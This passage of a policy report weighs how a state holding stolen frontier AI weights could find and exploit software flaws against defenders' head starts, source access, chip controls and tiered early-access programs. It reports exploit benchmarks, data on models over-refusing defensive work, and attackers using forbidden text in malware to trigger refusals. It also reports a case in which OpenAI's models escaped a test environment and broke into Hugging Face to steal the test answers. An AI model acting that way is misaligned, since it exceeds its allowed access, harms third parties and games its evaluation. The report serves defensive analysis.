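| 500 ($42.5 million) | 100 ($85,000) | 0.4 | 95 |

Where bugs are sparse, the thief gains a lot from the first $85,000 and little from the next $8.4 million, because the defenders have left only 37 bugs to find. The defenders can win here by spending five times their original budget, which leaves the thief about four bugs across all ten programs, down from 230. Where bugs are dense, the same increase barely helps the defenders, while a thief who spends a hundred times as much gets about 63 times as many bugs.

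Withers thinks that bugs are dense, and describes the supply of vulnerabilities in complex software as "effectively inexhaustible" given how it is currently built. If he is right, the thief can gain by concentrating a large budget on a few targets. The older studies of duplicate finds don't settle whether bugs are that dense.

Falling prices make the difference larger. Withers notes that the price of a given level of AI ability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, although the newest models stay expensive. At a tenth of the price, the original $8.5 million would pay for 1,000 runs on every program. That would leave about four bugs across all 1,000 programs if bugs are sparse, but about 9,000 in each program if they are dense. Withers was cautious about the argument. When he wrote, he thought AI would tend to favor defenders at the margin, and he said the effect of running costs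 would depend on how much future tools gain from longer runs. The AISI results since then suggest that longer runs help a good deal.

### One scan can protect every user

The 1,000 in the example is the number of programs, not the much larger number of places that use them. A thousand hospitals with the same browser don't need a thousand scans, because the browser's maker can search the code once, fix what it finds and send the fix to everyone. At $85 a run, 500 runs cost $42,500, or about four cents per user for a program with a million users. Withers similarly argues that defenders benefit because many of them can adopt the same tools for finding vulnerabilities, even when they have little else in common.

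Someone other than the maker can pay for the search. The volunteers who maintain the picture program may have no budget, but a phone company that builds the program into its products can afford to search it for flaws and report what it finds. Together, the defenders of widely used software can therefore spend much more than any one organization could, and probably more than a thief would spend on the same program.

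This reply fails for code that few people share. Suppose the hospital's own staff wrote a program that moves patient records between departments. A thorough search still costs $42,500, and the hospital has to pay all of it to protect only itself. Most organizations have some software like this, and most would not pay for the search. A thief who wanted that hospital's records would need to search only that program.

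The reply also fails for abandoned code. If the volunteers stopped maintaining the picture program, the phone company could still search it, but no one would be responsible for publishing a fix. Old routers and building controls contain a lot of abandoned software.

Attackers used to leave much of this code alone because it wasn't worth the effort. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues explain in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) that building an exploit takes about as much work for a program with a hundred users as for one with a million, so attackers concentrated on popular software. AI agents reduce that work, which makes small and badly maintained programs worth attacking. An intruder can then move from such a program to more important systems nearby. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* describes the effect on defenders. A company with 50 employees has been fairly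 safe from expert hackers because they had better targets, but it may lose that protection.

Zhuo and colleagues have in mind profit-seeking criminals, who want as many victims as possible. A state is more likely to target a particular ministry or power company. It would have attacked some obscure programs even when doing so took months of expert work, so the change matters less for its most important targets than for its many lesser ones.

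### How much compute a state could use

Hacking with a frontier model takes much less compute than training the model or serving it to the public, and a thief doesn't have to do either. Training takes roughly three times as much arithmetic per token as running the model. If the developer trained it on 30 trillion tokens, that took as much arithmetic as 900,000 hacking runs of 100 million tokens each, not counting experiments and failed training attempts. If ten million people each use 100,000 tokens a day, serving them takes a trillion tokens a day, as many as 10,000 of those hacking runs.

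The United States has tried to limit China's access to AI chips since 2022, mostly to slow the development and use of frontier models there. Chinese companies could still rent chips in other countries. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, used more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in a Norwegian data center (Morales, 2026, *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*). On November 19, 2026, a new US rule restricted such rentals. The Commerce Department bureau that issued it said the purpose was to stop companies from using rentals abroad to get around the existing limits (BIS, 2026).

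The rule requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that provides significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance in one data center or a group of linked ones. This unit combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, counts for about 15,800 units and a B300 for roughly 60,000, so the threshold is around 760 H100s or 200 B300s.

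A company training a frontier model would consider 200 chips almost nothing, but they make up 25 servers, enough for a hacking unit to do between 80,000 and 390,000 runs a year with a Qwen-sized model. That is 500 runs on each of 160 to 790 programs. With a model that needs ten times as much compute per run, the unit could still search between 16 and 79 programs, which is a long list of targets. So a thief could do serious damage with an amount of rented compute that the new rule doesn't cover, and could try to rent more through a front company based elsewhere.

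Buying chips is safer for a thief than renting them, because the owner of a rented data center might notice the stolen weights or the attacks. At the black-market price, 25 servers would cost up to $70 million, which a large intelligence service could afford. Supply doesn't seem to be an obstacle either. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of B300s went on sale after the rule took effect, and that one seller in Shenzhen said he also had Russian and Iranian customers.

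No government publishes how many chips its hackers have, so estimates of what a state thief could do are based on which chips are for sale and which ones its companies use. China's government could probably find 200 suitable chips by taking a small share of a large company's supply. Russia, Iran and North Korea have fewer chips to take and would depend more on smugglers. Chip controls are unlikely to stop a state from searching the ten programs it cares about most, but they could keep any of these states from searching thousands of programs as thoroughly as the makers do. They also make it much harder to train a successor to the stolen model.

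## Source code and knowledge of the target

More chips let a thief run the model more times, but they don't give the thief access to private source code. If the supplier of the hospital's booking system can show the model the source code and the thief can't, each of the supplier's runs has a higher chance pᵢ of finding a given bug, even though both sides use the same model. The size of that advantage depends on what the thief has instead of the code.

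### What a compiled program leaves out

Programmers write source code, and a tool called a compiler translates it into instructions for a processor. Many companies sell only the compiled program. In the source of the picture program, one line might multiply "width" by "height" to decide how much memory to set aside. A reader can quickly see what the two numbers are and that nothing has checked them. The compiled program has the same bug, but it is harder to recognize because the names and the programmers' comments are gone. A reader has to trace many instructions backward to learn that the numbers came from a file that an attacker could have written.

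Specialists recover part of the missing information with a disassembler, which lists a program's instructions in readable form, and a decompiler, which reconstructs source code that could have produced them. Microsoft also publishes debug symbols for Windows that give function names.

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much these aids matter by having OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol search 12 compiled parts of the Windows kernel. With symbols and a free decompiler, the model found 70 bugs on average. Without the symbols it found 44, or 37% fewer, and without the decompiler and its related tools it found 23, or 67% fewer. The researchers ran each reduced setup only once, and removing symbols lowered the count only in code that handles file systems. The results show that more readable code helps the model, but not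 how much Microsoft gains from having the source code, because the researchers never tested the model with it.

### What else the owner has

The owner of a program has its change history, which shows what kinds of mistakes its programmers have made, and crash reports, which show where it fails in practice. The owner also has design documents that describe what the program is supposed to do. Without them, a model may overlook a flaw that lets a receptionist open a surgeon's notes. The owner has tests for each part of the program and spare copies to attack without harming anyone. A thief can also buy a copy of many products to attack, but not of a program that runs only on its supplier's servers.

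Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes a system that uses some of this knowledge. More than 100 specialized AI agents search the company's code, using past changes to work out where an attacker might get in. Engineers can add what they know about a component as a plugin. One plugin can build a file to test whether a suspected bug in the Windows logging system is real. The agents helped Microsoft find 16 new vulnerabilities in Windows networking and login code, four of them critical. On old versions of two components, the agents found 96% of the 28 bugs Microsoft had confirmed in one component over five years, and all seven in the other.

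Microsoft cautions that the results on old bugs don't predict how many new ones the system will find. It also didn't report any runs without source code, so the results don't show how much the code helped apart from the plugins and agents. Microsoft's agents run on frontier models, and stolen weights would also let a thief study the model that defenders' tools run on.

### Open, closed and hosted software

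With open-source software, such as Firefox or the picture program, the thief and the defenders can read the same code. The maintainers keep little private, mainly reports of bugs they haven't fixed yet. Open code also lets other defenders help, as when a phone company searches the picture program for bugs at its own expense.

The maker of a closed product such as Windows has the source code, while the thief and the maker's customers have only the compiled program. A hospital checking its own copy of Windows would therefore have the same handicap as the thief. Only the maker has the advantage of the source code, and it helps only if the maker searches the code for flaws.

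With a hosted service, the thief doesn't even have the compiled program. If the booking system runs on its supplier's servers, the thief can only send it requests and study the replies. The supplier can record those requests, so a long search for flaws might reveal the thief.

Suppose that in the program with 100 bugs and a 1% chance of finding each one per run, working without source halves the thief's chance to 0.5%. According to the formula, after 100 runs each, with the defenders fixing all they find, the thief has about 14 thief-only bugs instead of 23. The thief can get back to 23 by making 200 runs, so in this example keeping the source private has the same effect as halving the thief's compute.

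After 500 runs each, the thief's lack of source code hardly matters, because the defenders have found nearly everything. The expected number of bugs that only the thief has found is 0.60 instead of 0.65. If the defenders fix only half of what they find, the thief has 46 bugs instead of 50. Keeping source code private therefore helps most while defenders are still searching, and does little to make up for slow repairs. It helps more if some bugs can't be found without the source, since extra runs would never reveal them.

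### Exploits built from patches

A patch shows an attacker where a bug was in both open-source and closed-source software. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could turn patches for both kinds of software into exploits, with the safeguards on the company's public models switched off.

Xiao and colleagues took 18 patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine, the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. They gave each model the published source code change, Mozilla's severity rating, and compiled versions of the engine from before and after the fix. They removed the test that Mozilla's developers had written for the fix and withheld the private bug report. Each model had three attempts at each patch, with three million tokens per attempt, to crash the old version without crashing the new one. It then had three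 more attempts to turn a successful crash into an exploit that could read a secret file outside the engine's reach.

The test on closed software used 21 Windows kernel vulnerabilities from January and February 2026, too recent for any of the models to have seen in training. A model received the old and new compiled programs, the public symbols, a decompiled copy of the old program, a list of the functions that had changed, and Microsoft's short advisory. It had to start as an ordinary user and gain full control of the machine.

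| Result | Firefox, with the source of the change | Windows kernel, without source |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Patches that Mythos Preview turned into a crash | 14 | 18 |
| Time to its first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Patches that Mythos Preview turned into a full exploit | 8 | 8 |
| Patches that Opus 4.8 turned into a full exploit | 2 | 0 |

The 18 Windows crashes cost about $2,200 in total. The eight full exploits cost $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model produced a full exploit. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 vulnerabilities as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14, and it gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated unlikely.

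Closed source does little to stop an attacker with a model this good from exploiting a flaw that Microsoft has already patched. The work used to require scarce experts and now costs a few thousand dollars. A thief could do it for every monthly batch of Windows patches and attack machines that haven't yet installed them.

Mythos Preview succeeded with 44% of the Firefox patches and 38% of the Windows patches, but the difference doesn't measure the value of source code. The goal was to escape from a standalone browser engine in the Firefox tests and to take over a machine in the Windows tests. The programs and kinds of flaw also differed, and only the Windows tests supplied an advisory. Even if everything else had been equal, samples this small would be consistent with source code raising the success rate by 34 points or lowering it by 23.

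A patch also removes much of the need for source code because it points the model to a few changed functions, whereas a thief looking for a zero-day has to search the whole program. The study therefore provides little evidence about how well closed source hides bugs that nobody has fixed.

### The same targets with and without source

A fairer test gives the same model the same program with and without its source code. *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026) did this with 20 small network services, each containing one deliberate flaw. It made 600 attempts in all, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4 and Kimi K2. The agents found the flaw and proved that it was real in 67.0% of attempts with the source and 32.7% without it.

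The gap was wider for programs written in C than for those in Python. On ten Python web services, the success rate was 88% with source and 61% without. On ten services written in C, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves, it was 46% with source and 5% without. For three of the C services, the agents succeeded in at least two-thirds of attempts with source and in none of 15 without it, so extra runs might not help a thief much against those services.

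Using three independent agents instead of one raised the success rate from 33% to 53% without source code, but only from 68% to 75% with it. Three agents without the code still succeeded less often than one agent with it.

These results apply best to hosted services, because the agents without source had only a network address and no compiled program to take apart. The services were also tiny, at 15 to 44 lines of code each. A model can read a program that short all at once. In a real booking system it would have to choose where to look, so the advantage of having source could be larger or smaller.

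XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, has run similar comparisons on web applications with known flaws. Ziegler (2026), in *GPT-5.5*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better without source code than the older GPT-5 did with it. When GPT-5.5 also had the source code, it found so many of the flaws that the test was no longer much use. A better model can make up for missing source code, but when both sides have that model, the side with the source code still has an advantage.

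A second evaluation in *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) compared how Mythos Preview performed without the source code and without the running website. The model did worse without the website, even though every flaw in the test was visible in the code. A thief attacking a hosted service would still have access to the website, the more useful of the two, while the service's operator would have both. XBOW sells testing of live sites, so it has an interest in this result. Its test applications are also open source, and a model may have memorized some of their code in training, which would make working without source look easier than it is.

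### Turning compiled programs back into source

A thief who has a compiled program can use the stolen model to reconstruct the program's source code. Carlini and colleagues had Mythos Preview write a plausible version of the source, then asked it to find vulnerabilities using both this version and the original program. They report finding flaws this way in closed-source browsers and operating systems, including some that gave them full control of smartphones.

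The reconstruction may contain mistakes. A model rewriting the picture program might add the missing size check because such programs usually have one, and the copy would then lack a bug that is still in the original. This is a good reason to check every finding against the compiled program, as Carlini and colleagues told the model to do. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) points out that researchers have mostly judged AI decompilers on narrow benchmarks, such as whether the rebuilt code compiles and runs correctly. A program can pass such tests and still differ from the original in the rare cases that matter to an attacker. *VulDec* (2026) notes that automatic flaw detectors designed for source code tend to perform worse or fail on decompiled code.

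Frontier models find many bugs in compiled programs despite these problems. In Kim and colleagues' main comparison, GPT-6 Sol found 116 bugs in the 12 Windows components without being told where to look, for $4,318, or about $37 each. Across all the models and experiments, 146 of the bugs still crashed a version of Windows released nine months later. Microsoft had not removed them despite its advantages as the owner, although many would let an attacker do no more than crash the machine or read some of its memory.

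The three open-weight models in the same comparison found between 13 and 19 bugs each. The best of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, cost only $11 per bug, but it found just two in the last third of its token budget, so a longer search probably wouldn't have brought it close to GPT-6 Sol. A state that already has free models might therefore gain more from stolen frontier weights when it attacks closed products than we would expect from these models' results on source code.

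The harness also seems to matter more when the source code is unavailable. In *Agentic Vulnerability Reasoning on COTS Binaries*, Lee, Kim and Zhang (2026) tested agents on compiled Windows programs with known flaws. Their specialized harness produced a confirmed crash in 67.5% of cases, while ordinary coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex produced none with their default settings. A thief would need such tools too, though Mythos Preview built its Windows exploits with little more than a command line and standard reverse-engineering programs.

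As decompilation improves, makers of closed software will have less time before attackers can read their fixes. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) expect open-weight models to get better at this too, although they haven't tested it. They advise keeping each fix private until it is ready to ship. That would help an open-source project more than Microsoft, whose patches attackers can study from the day it releases them.

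### Stealing the source as well

A state that can steal a model's weights can probably steal source code from many software companies. In October 2025, the US security company F5 disclosed that state hackers had taken some of the source code for BIG-IP, its flagship product line. The hackers had long-term access to F5's network, according to The Hacker News' *F5 Breach Exposes BIG-IP Source Code* (2025). F5 learned of the breach on August 9 and delayed the announcement at the US Department of Justice's request. The hackers also took information about undisclosed vulnerabilities that F5 was still fixing, according to Computer Weekly's *F5 admits nation-state actor stole BIG-IP source code*.

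A break-in like this would help the holder of a stolen model in two ways. The source code would raise the thief's pᵢ toward the maker's own level. The list of unfixed vulnerabilities would add to the thief-only bugs before the thief even runs the model.

Hackers have since used stolen credentials to take source code from Meta, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Meta Says Hackers Took Code, Personal Data of 1,500 in GitHub Breach*. In November 2026, the German software company SAP confirmed a security incident but did not disclose its extent. *Software giant SAP confirms cyber incident amid reports of source code breach* (Antoniuk, 2026) cites a Der Spiegel report that the intruders had obtained employees' login tokens, with which they could copy and modify SAP's code. Anyone able to modify a program's source code could plant a new flaw instead of searching for an existing one.

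The code behind hosted services can leak too. The security company CrowdSec (2026) said that the private code for its online console leaked in May 2026 and that it learned of the leak only on September 16. It saw no immediate threat, because it had audited the code regularly and most of it had changed substantially since the leak. Stolen source code goes out of date as programmers change the original, but for those four months CrowdSec had no reason to think that anyone else could search its code.

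## Early access: which defenders get the model first, and for how long

Defenders gain most from searching their code before the thief has the model. A defender's head start is the time between when it can first use the model and when an attacker can. Head starts differ because AI companies don't give every defender access on the same day. If a browser maker gets the model on April 1, the supplier of a hospital's booking system gets it on June 1, and a thief copies it on July 1, the browser maker has a three-month head start and the supplier has one month.

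### What a few months are worth

Suppose a defender's work with the model halves the number of findable bugs every three months. After a head start of H months, the share still open is:

(1/2)^(H/3)

Five months leave about 31% of the bugs, and a year leaves about 6%. Getting down to 1% takes about 20 months.

In the program with 100 bugs, each run has a 1% chance of finding each bug. Suppose the defenders make 23 runs a month and fix everything they find, and the thief starts five months later and searches at the same pace. Three months after the thief starts, there are about 8 bugs that only the thief has found, compared with 25 if both sides had started together. The head start keeps this number at 31% of what it would have been, however long both sides search, because each of those bugs also had to escape the defenders' first 115 runs.

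The three-month halving time is only an illustration, and several things could slow progress. In the program with 10,000 harder bugs, the same 115 runs leave 99% of them unfound. Defenders who fix only half of the bugs they find still have 66 of the original 100 open after five months. If programmers add five findable bugs a month, 46 are open after five months instead of 31, and the number never falls below about 22.

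### When the theft comes before the release

Defenders have no head start if a thief gets the model on the same day they do, and a negative one if the thief gets it first. The second case is quite possible because AI companies hold stronger models than they offer. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying its Astra model, which had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On September 1, the company was still preparing the release and planned to limit the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A thief who copied Astra when OpenAI announced the delay would have had it at least three weeks before the public did.

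In the 100-bug program, a thief who searches alone for three months finds 50 bugs, none of which the defenders have fixed. When both sides start together, the number of bugs the thief has found and the defenders haven't fixed peaks at half that, 25. Even if the thief stopped searching after the three months alone, the defenders would need another three months to fix half of the 50.

A developer can reduce this problem by searching other people's software for flaws before it releases the model. Anthropic spent several weeks doing so with Mythos Preview. OpenAI used its GPT-5.6-Cyber model to study the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser and found two unknown flaws that an attacker could have combined. Such searches help open-source projects most, because the developer can read their code. The developer would have no more information about the hospital's booking system than the thief.

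### Glasswing, Trusted Access and Daybreak

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its early-access program for Mythos Preview, on April 7, 2026, with eleven partners: the technology companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services; the chipmakers Nvidia and Broadcom; the network and security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model on their own code and on open-source programs. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), many partners had already been using it for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 for every million tokens the model read and $125 for every million it wrote.

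On June 2, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including providers of power, water, healthcare and communications. They had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The new members also included NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

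OpenAI chose a larger group with lighter checks. It promised defenders tiered access in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025) and opened a program called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. A week after Glasswing began, it started expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also offered vetted security specialists GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less and to analyze compiled programs. In *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company objected to having anyone "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

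In May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, a set of security products and services. On August 10 it split Daybreak's trusted access into two tiers, Blue for everyday defensive work and Red for advanced research and authorized attacks. Anthropic made a similar change on October 6, when it moved Glasswing's members into the top tier of an enlarged Cyber Verification Program. The table compares the two programs' terms in late 2026, based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and OpenAI's Daybreak help page.

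| Tier | Who can apply | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis and checking of flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users each | Authorized attacks and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users each, after a review with the US government | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids |
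| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations and individuals | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and some other models, but not on GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, plus specialized security models |

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has slowed the longer reviews. *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newest model in the family, starts at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of the first Glasswing prices.

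These dates gave the groups unequal head starts. Suppose a thief had copied Mythos Preview on July 7, and that each group, starting the day it officially got access, had halved its findable bugs every three months.

| Defender | Access to a Mythos model | Head start | Findable bugs left on July 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing launch partner | April 7 | 13 weeks | 50% |
| Organization added in June | June 2 | 5 weeks | 77% |
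| Security team admitted in October | October 6 | −13 weeks | 100% |

The October team would at least get a newer model than the stolen one. From June, it could also have used Fable 5, which has stronger filters.

Without a theft, the head start lasts until attackers can get an equally good model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without safeguards. In that time, an organization that joined on June 2 could have cut its findable bugs to between 25% and 6% of the original number. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare.

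### Differential access

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had proposed programs like these in May 2025. It called the idea differential access, meaning that developers should decide who can use an AI model's hacking skills in a way that gives defenders an advantage. IAPS's *Asymmetry by Design* describes three approaches, which become stricter as the skills become more dangerous:

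- Promote Access is for lower-risk skills. The developer makes them widely available and actively encourages important defenders to adopt them.
- Manage Access is for medium-risk skills. The developer controls who gets them and puts certain defenders first.
- Deny by Default is for higher-risk skills. Only selected defenders get them.

Even Deny by Default, the strictest approach, gives some defenders access so that they can prepare before attackers catch up. Glasswing in April was close to this approach, while OpenAI's program looked more like Manage Access. IAPS also wants developers to consider each defender's capabilities and role, since a model is more useful to a team that can act on its findings.

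Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), two of the researchers behind the proposal, later argued in *Beyond Glasswing* that access alone would waste the head start. They compared restricted access to a pandemic lockdown, which gives people time to develop and distribute a vaccine but does not cure anyone. They wanted governments to decide which defenders need help first, pay for tools that those defenders can run, and send engineers to install them.

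One way to choose who gets the model first is to pick companies with many customers, such as cloud providers, because improving their tools protects many organizations at once. The other is to pick the places where a successful attack would do the most harm, such as water and power systems. Glasswing's launch partners mostly fit the first description, and the June expansion added more of the second. Defenders in the second group may get less out of the model, because a water company, for example, has fewer programmers than Google and depends on its suppliers for many of its fixes.

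### The defenders who are left out

The R Street Institute, a US think tank that favors free markets, objects that tiered access keeps good tools from defenders without keeping them from attackers. It says a selective program favors large and well-known companies, while attackers can use open-weight models. It cites a test by the security company Aisle in which all eight open-weight models detected a flaw that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and detecting the flaw there is much easier than finding it in the whole FreeBSD operating system.

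R Street also expects a bank to beat an attacker that has the same AI model, because the bank can scan its own source code and permanently fix what it finds. That is a reasonable argument for giving the bank the model, but it assumes the bank has time to finish. If the attacker has already had the model for three months, the bank has to find and fix flaws that the attacker may be using.

Ee and Kraprayoon share part of this objection, though they support restricted access. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities were mostly outside the first Glasswing group, and many have old systems and too few security staff. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, add that the US government writes some of its own software, which only the government can fix. They also note that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models, so some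 defenders couldn't afford to use it widely even if they had access.

A hospital may not need the model itself if the makers of its software have it, since one scan can protect every user. Security companies can also use a model on a customer's behalf. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) lists partners that may do this, such as Accenture, CrowdStrike and Cloudflare, while the customer gets no direct access. In *Daybreak*, OpenAI separately promises $1 billion in subsidized access over six months for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. None of this helps much with any program the hospital's own staff wrote, unless somebody pays a partner to examine it.

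Defenders without the newest model can also start with an older one. Phil Venables, a former head of security at Google Cloud, told Axios that companies that couldn't get Mythos found "a ton of vulnerabilities" with models they already had. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* also reports that Aisle's system, which combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, while Mythos Preview found one. So a good harness, the software that directs the models, can matter more than having the newest model, at least on one well-studied program. But defenders using an older model would still miss the bugs that only the stolen model can find.

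Restricted access is usually defended as a way to delay attackers. It probably does delay criminals who would have signed up as customers, but it does much less against a state that steals the weights from the developer. A hospital with an account can use the model but doesn't hold a copy of it, so keeping the hospital out hardly makes the weights harder to steal. Each month of restriction therefore shortens the excluded defenders' head start over such a thief by a month and barely changes the date of the theft. If the developer learned of a theft, it would have a strong reason to let in more defenders quickly, though it would still have to consider the attackers who had no copy.

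### Defenders who have the model but can't fully use it

Access on paper can give a defender less than the thief has. Developers' safeguards can't always tell an attack from a test of whether an attack would work. To measure this, OpenAI gave its models requests that involved building chains of exploits, bypassing logins and gaining higher privileges. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports these completion rates:

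| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, normal safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the filters around the model, but the model's trained refusals remain, and they blocked nearly all of these requests. The test covered only the most sensitive kinds of work, so the result doesn't mean that Blue users fail at 98% of their tasks. A defender may not need to make any such requests to find a flaw and write a patch, but sometimes needs them to prove that the flaw is serious, so that a busy maintainer deals with it first. A thief who has trained the refusals out of a stolen copy can use it for all of this work.

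Other developers' models have the same problem. The nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so often, while the open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Anthropic warns that its safeguards may block some permitted work even for members of its verification program. Attackers have also begun putting forbidden text into malicious software so that a defender's model will refuse to examine it.

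A government can take the model away altogether. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic received a US order barring all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it complied by switching off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known flaws, and said that other public models could find them too.

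The government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organizations on June 26. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that these included over 100 companies and federal agencies. The controls ended on June 30 and Fable 5 returned the next day, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

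Fable 5's users had lost access for 19 days. If a defender relied on one model and had five months before a theft, a break of that length would leave 36% of its findable bugs open at the time of the theft, instead of 31%. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which would have reduced this modest loss further. A suspension after a theft would be worse, because the thief's copy would keep running while the defenders' model was off.

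On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its network and taken more than 17,000 recorded actions over a weekend. Its staff submitted the attacker's commands and code to commercial AI models to help reconstruct the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The attacker faced no such refusals. The staff switched to the model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which cut days of work to hours and kept stolen passwords and keys inside the company, according to *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* by the technology consultancy WWT.

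On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that the intruders had been two of its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased one. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills with refusals turned off. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in.

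Hugging Face was in much the same position as a defender after a theft, although nobody had stolen any weights. It faced a model that it couldn't yet use, so its head start was negative. It recommended that other defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. They can also keep using such a model if a provider suspends their access to its models. The model they run may be weaker than a stolen frontier model, but reconstructing an attack from records doesn't necessarily take as much skill as carrying one out.

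### When the remedy takes longer than the head start

Each fix discussed so far is a patch that a software maker can write in days or weeks, but some weaknesses take far longer to remove. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography uses mathematics to keep messages secret and prove who sent them. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so correcting a programming mistake won't remove them.

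The companies told the US government about the findings, restricted access to them and kept their methods secret. They said there was no immediate threat to the public. The remedy is to move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The US standards for these methods use different mathematics and don't have these weaknesses. Both companies had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027, and to move critical systems earlier.

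Changing cryptography is slow because the two ends of a connection have to agree on the method. The hospital can't switch its booking system until the supplier's servers and the patients' phones support the new method. Some old equipment has its cryptography built in and may need replacing. There is one known problem, and each system stays exposed to it until its owner finishes switching. This differs from a search that halves the number of bugs every three months.

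The period of danger is the time the move takes minus the head start. If a state stole one of the unreleased models and found a usable version of the same weakness three months after the announcement, a company that needs seven months to switch would be exposed for four months. A hospital that needs three years would be exposed for 33 months. The two companies have not published exactly when they discovered the weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell how much of the head start had passed by December. But the companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that a thief with one of their models might find them too.

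Even an organization that switches encryption methods in time may have older secrets at risk. Spies can record encrypted messages today, and if a weakness later lets them decrypt those messages, switching in 2027 won't protect what was sent in 2026.

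## Labor: checking, fixing and attacking

A head start helps users only if defenders use it to release fixes, and much of that work still depends on people. In the formula, this work determines f, the share of the bugs defenders find that they also fix. A thief also has work to do after finding a bug, but doesn't need a maintainer's cooperation and can stop once a few attacks succeed.

### From a finding to a released fix

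If the model reports the missing check in the picture program, defenders then have to reproduce the crash, judge how serious it is, report it to the volunteers, write a fix, test it and release a new version.

A model can do most of the work of reproducing a flaw, by building a picture file with a false width and running the program on it. Anthropic still has six outside security firms repeat this work for many of the flaws it finds in open-source software. Anthropic (2026) reports on its public dashboard that by November 2 the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 94.2% of them real. That rate includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws the maintainers don't intend to fix.

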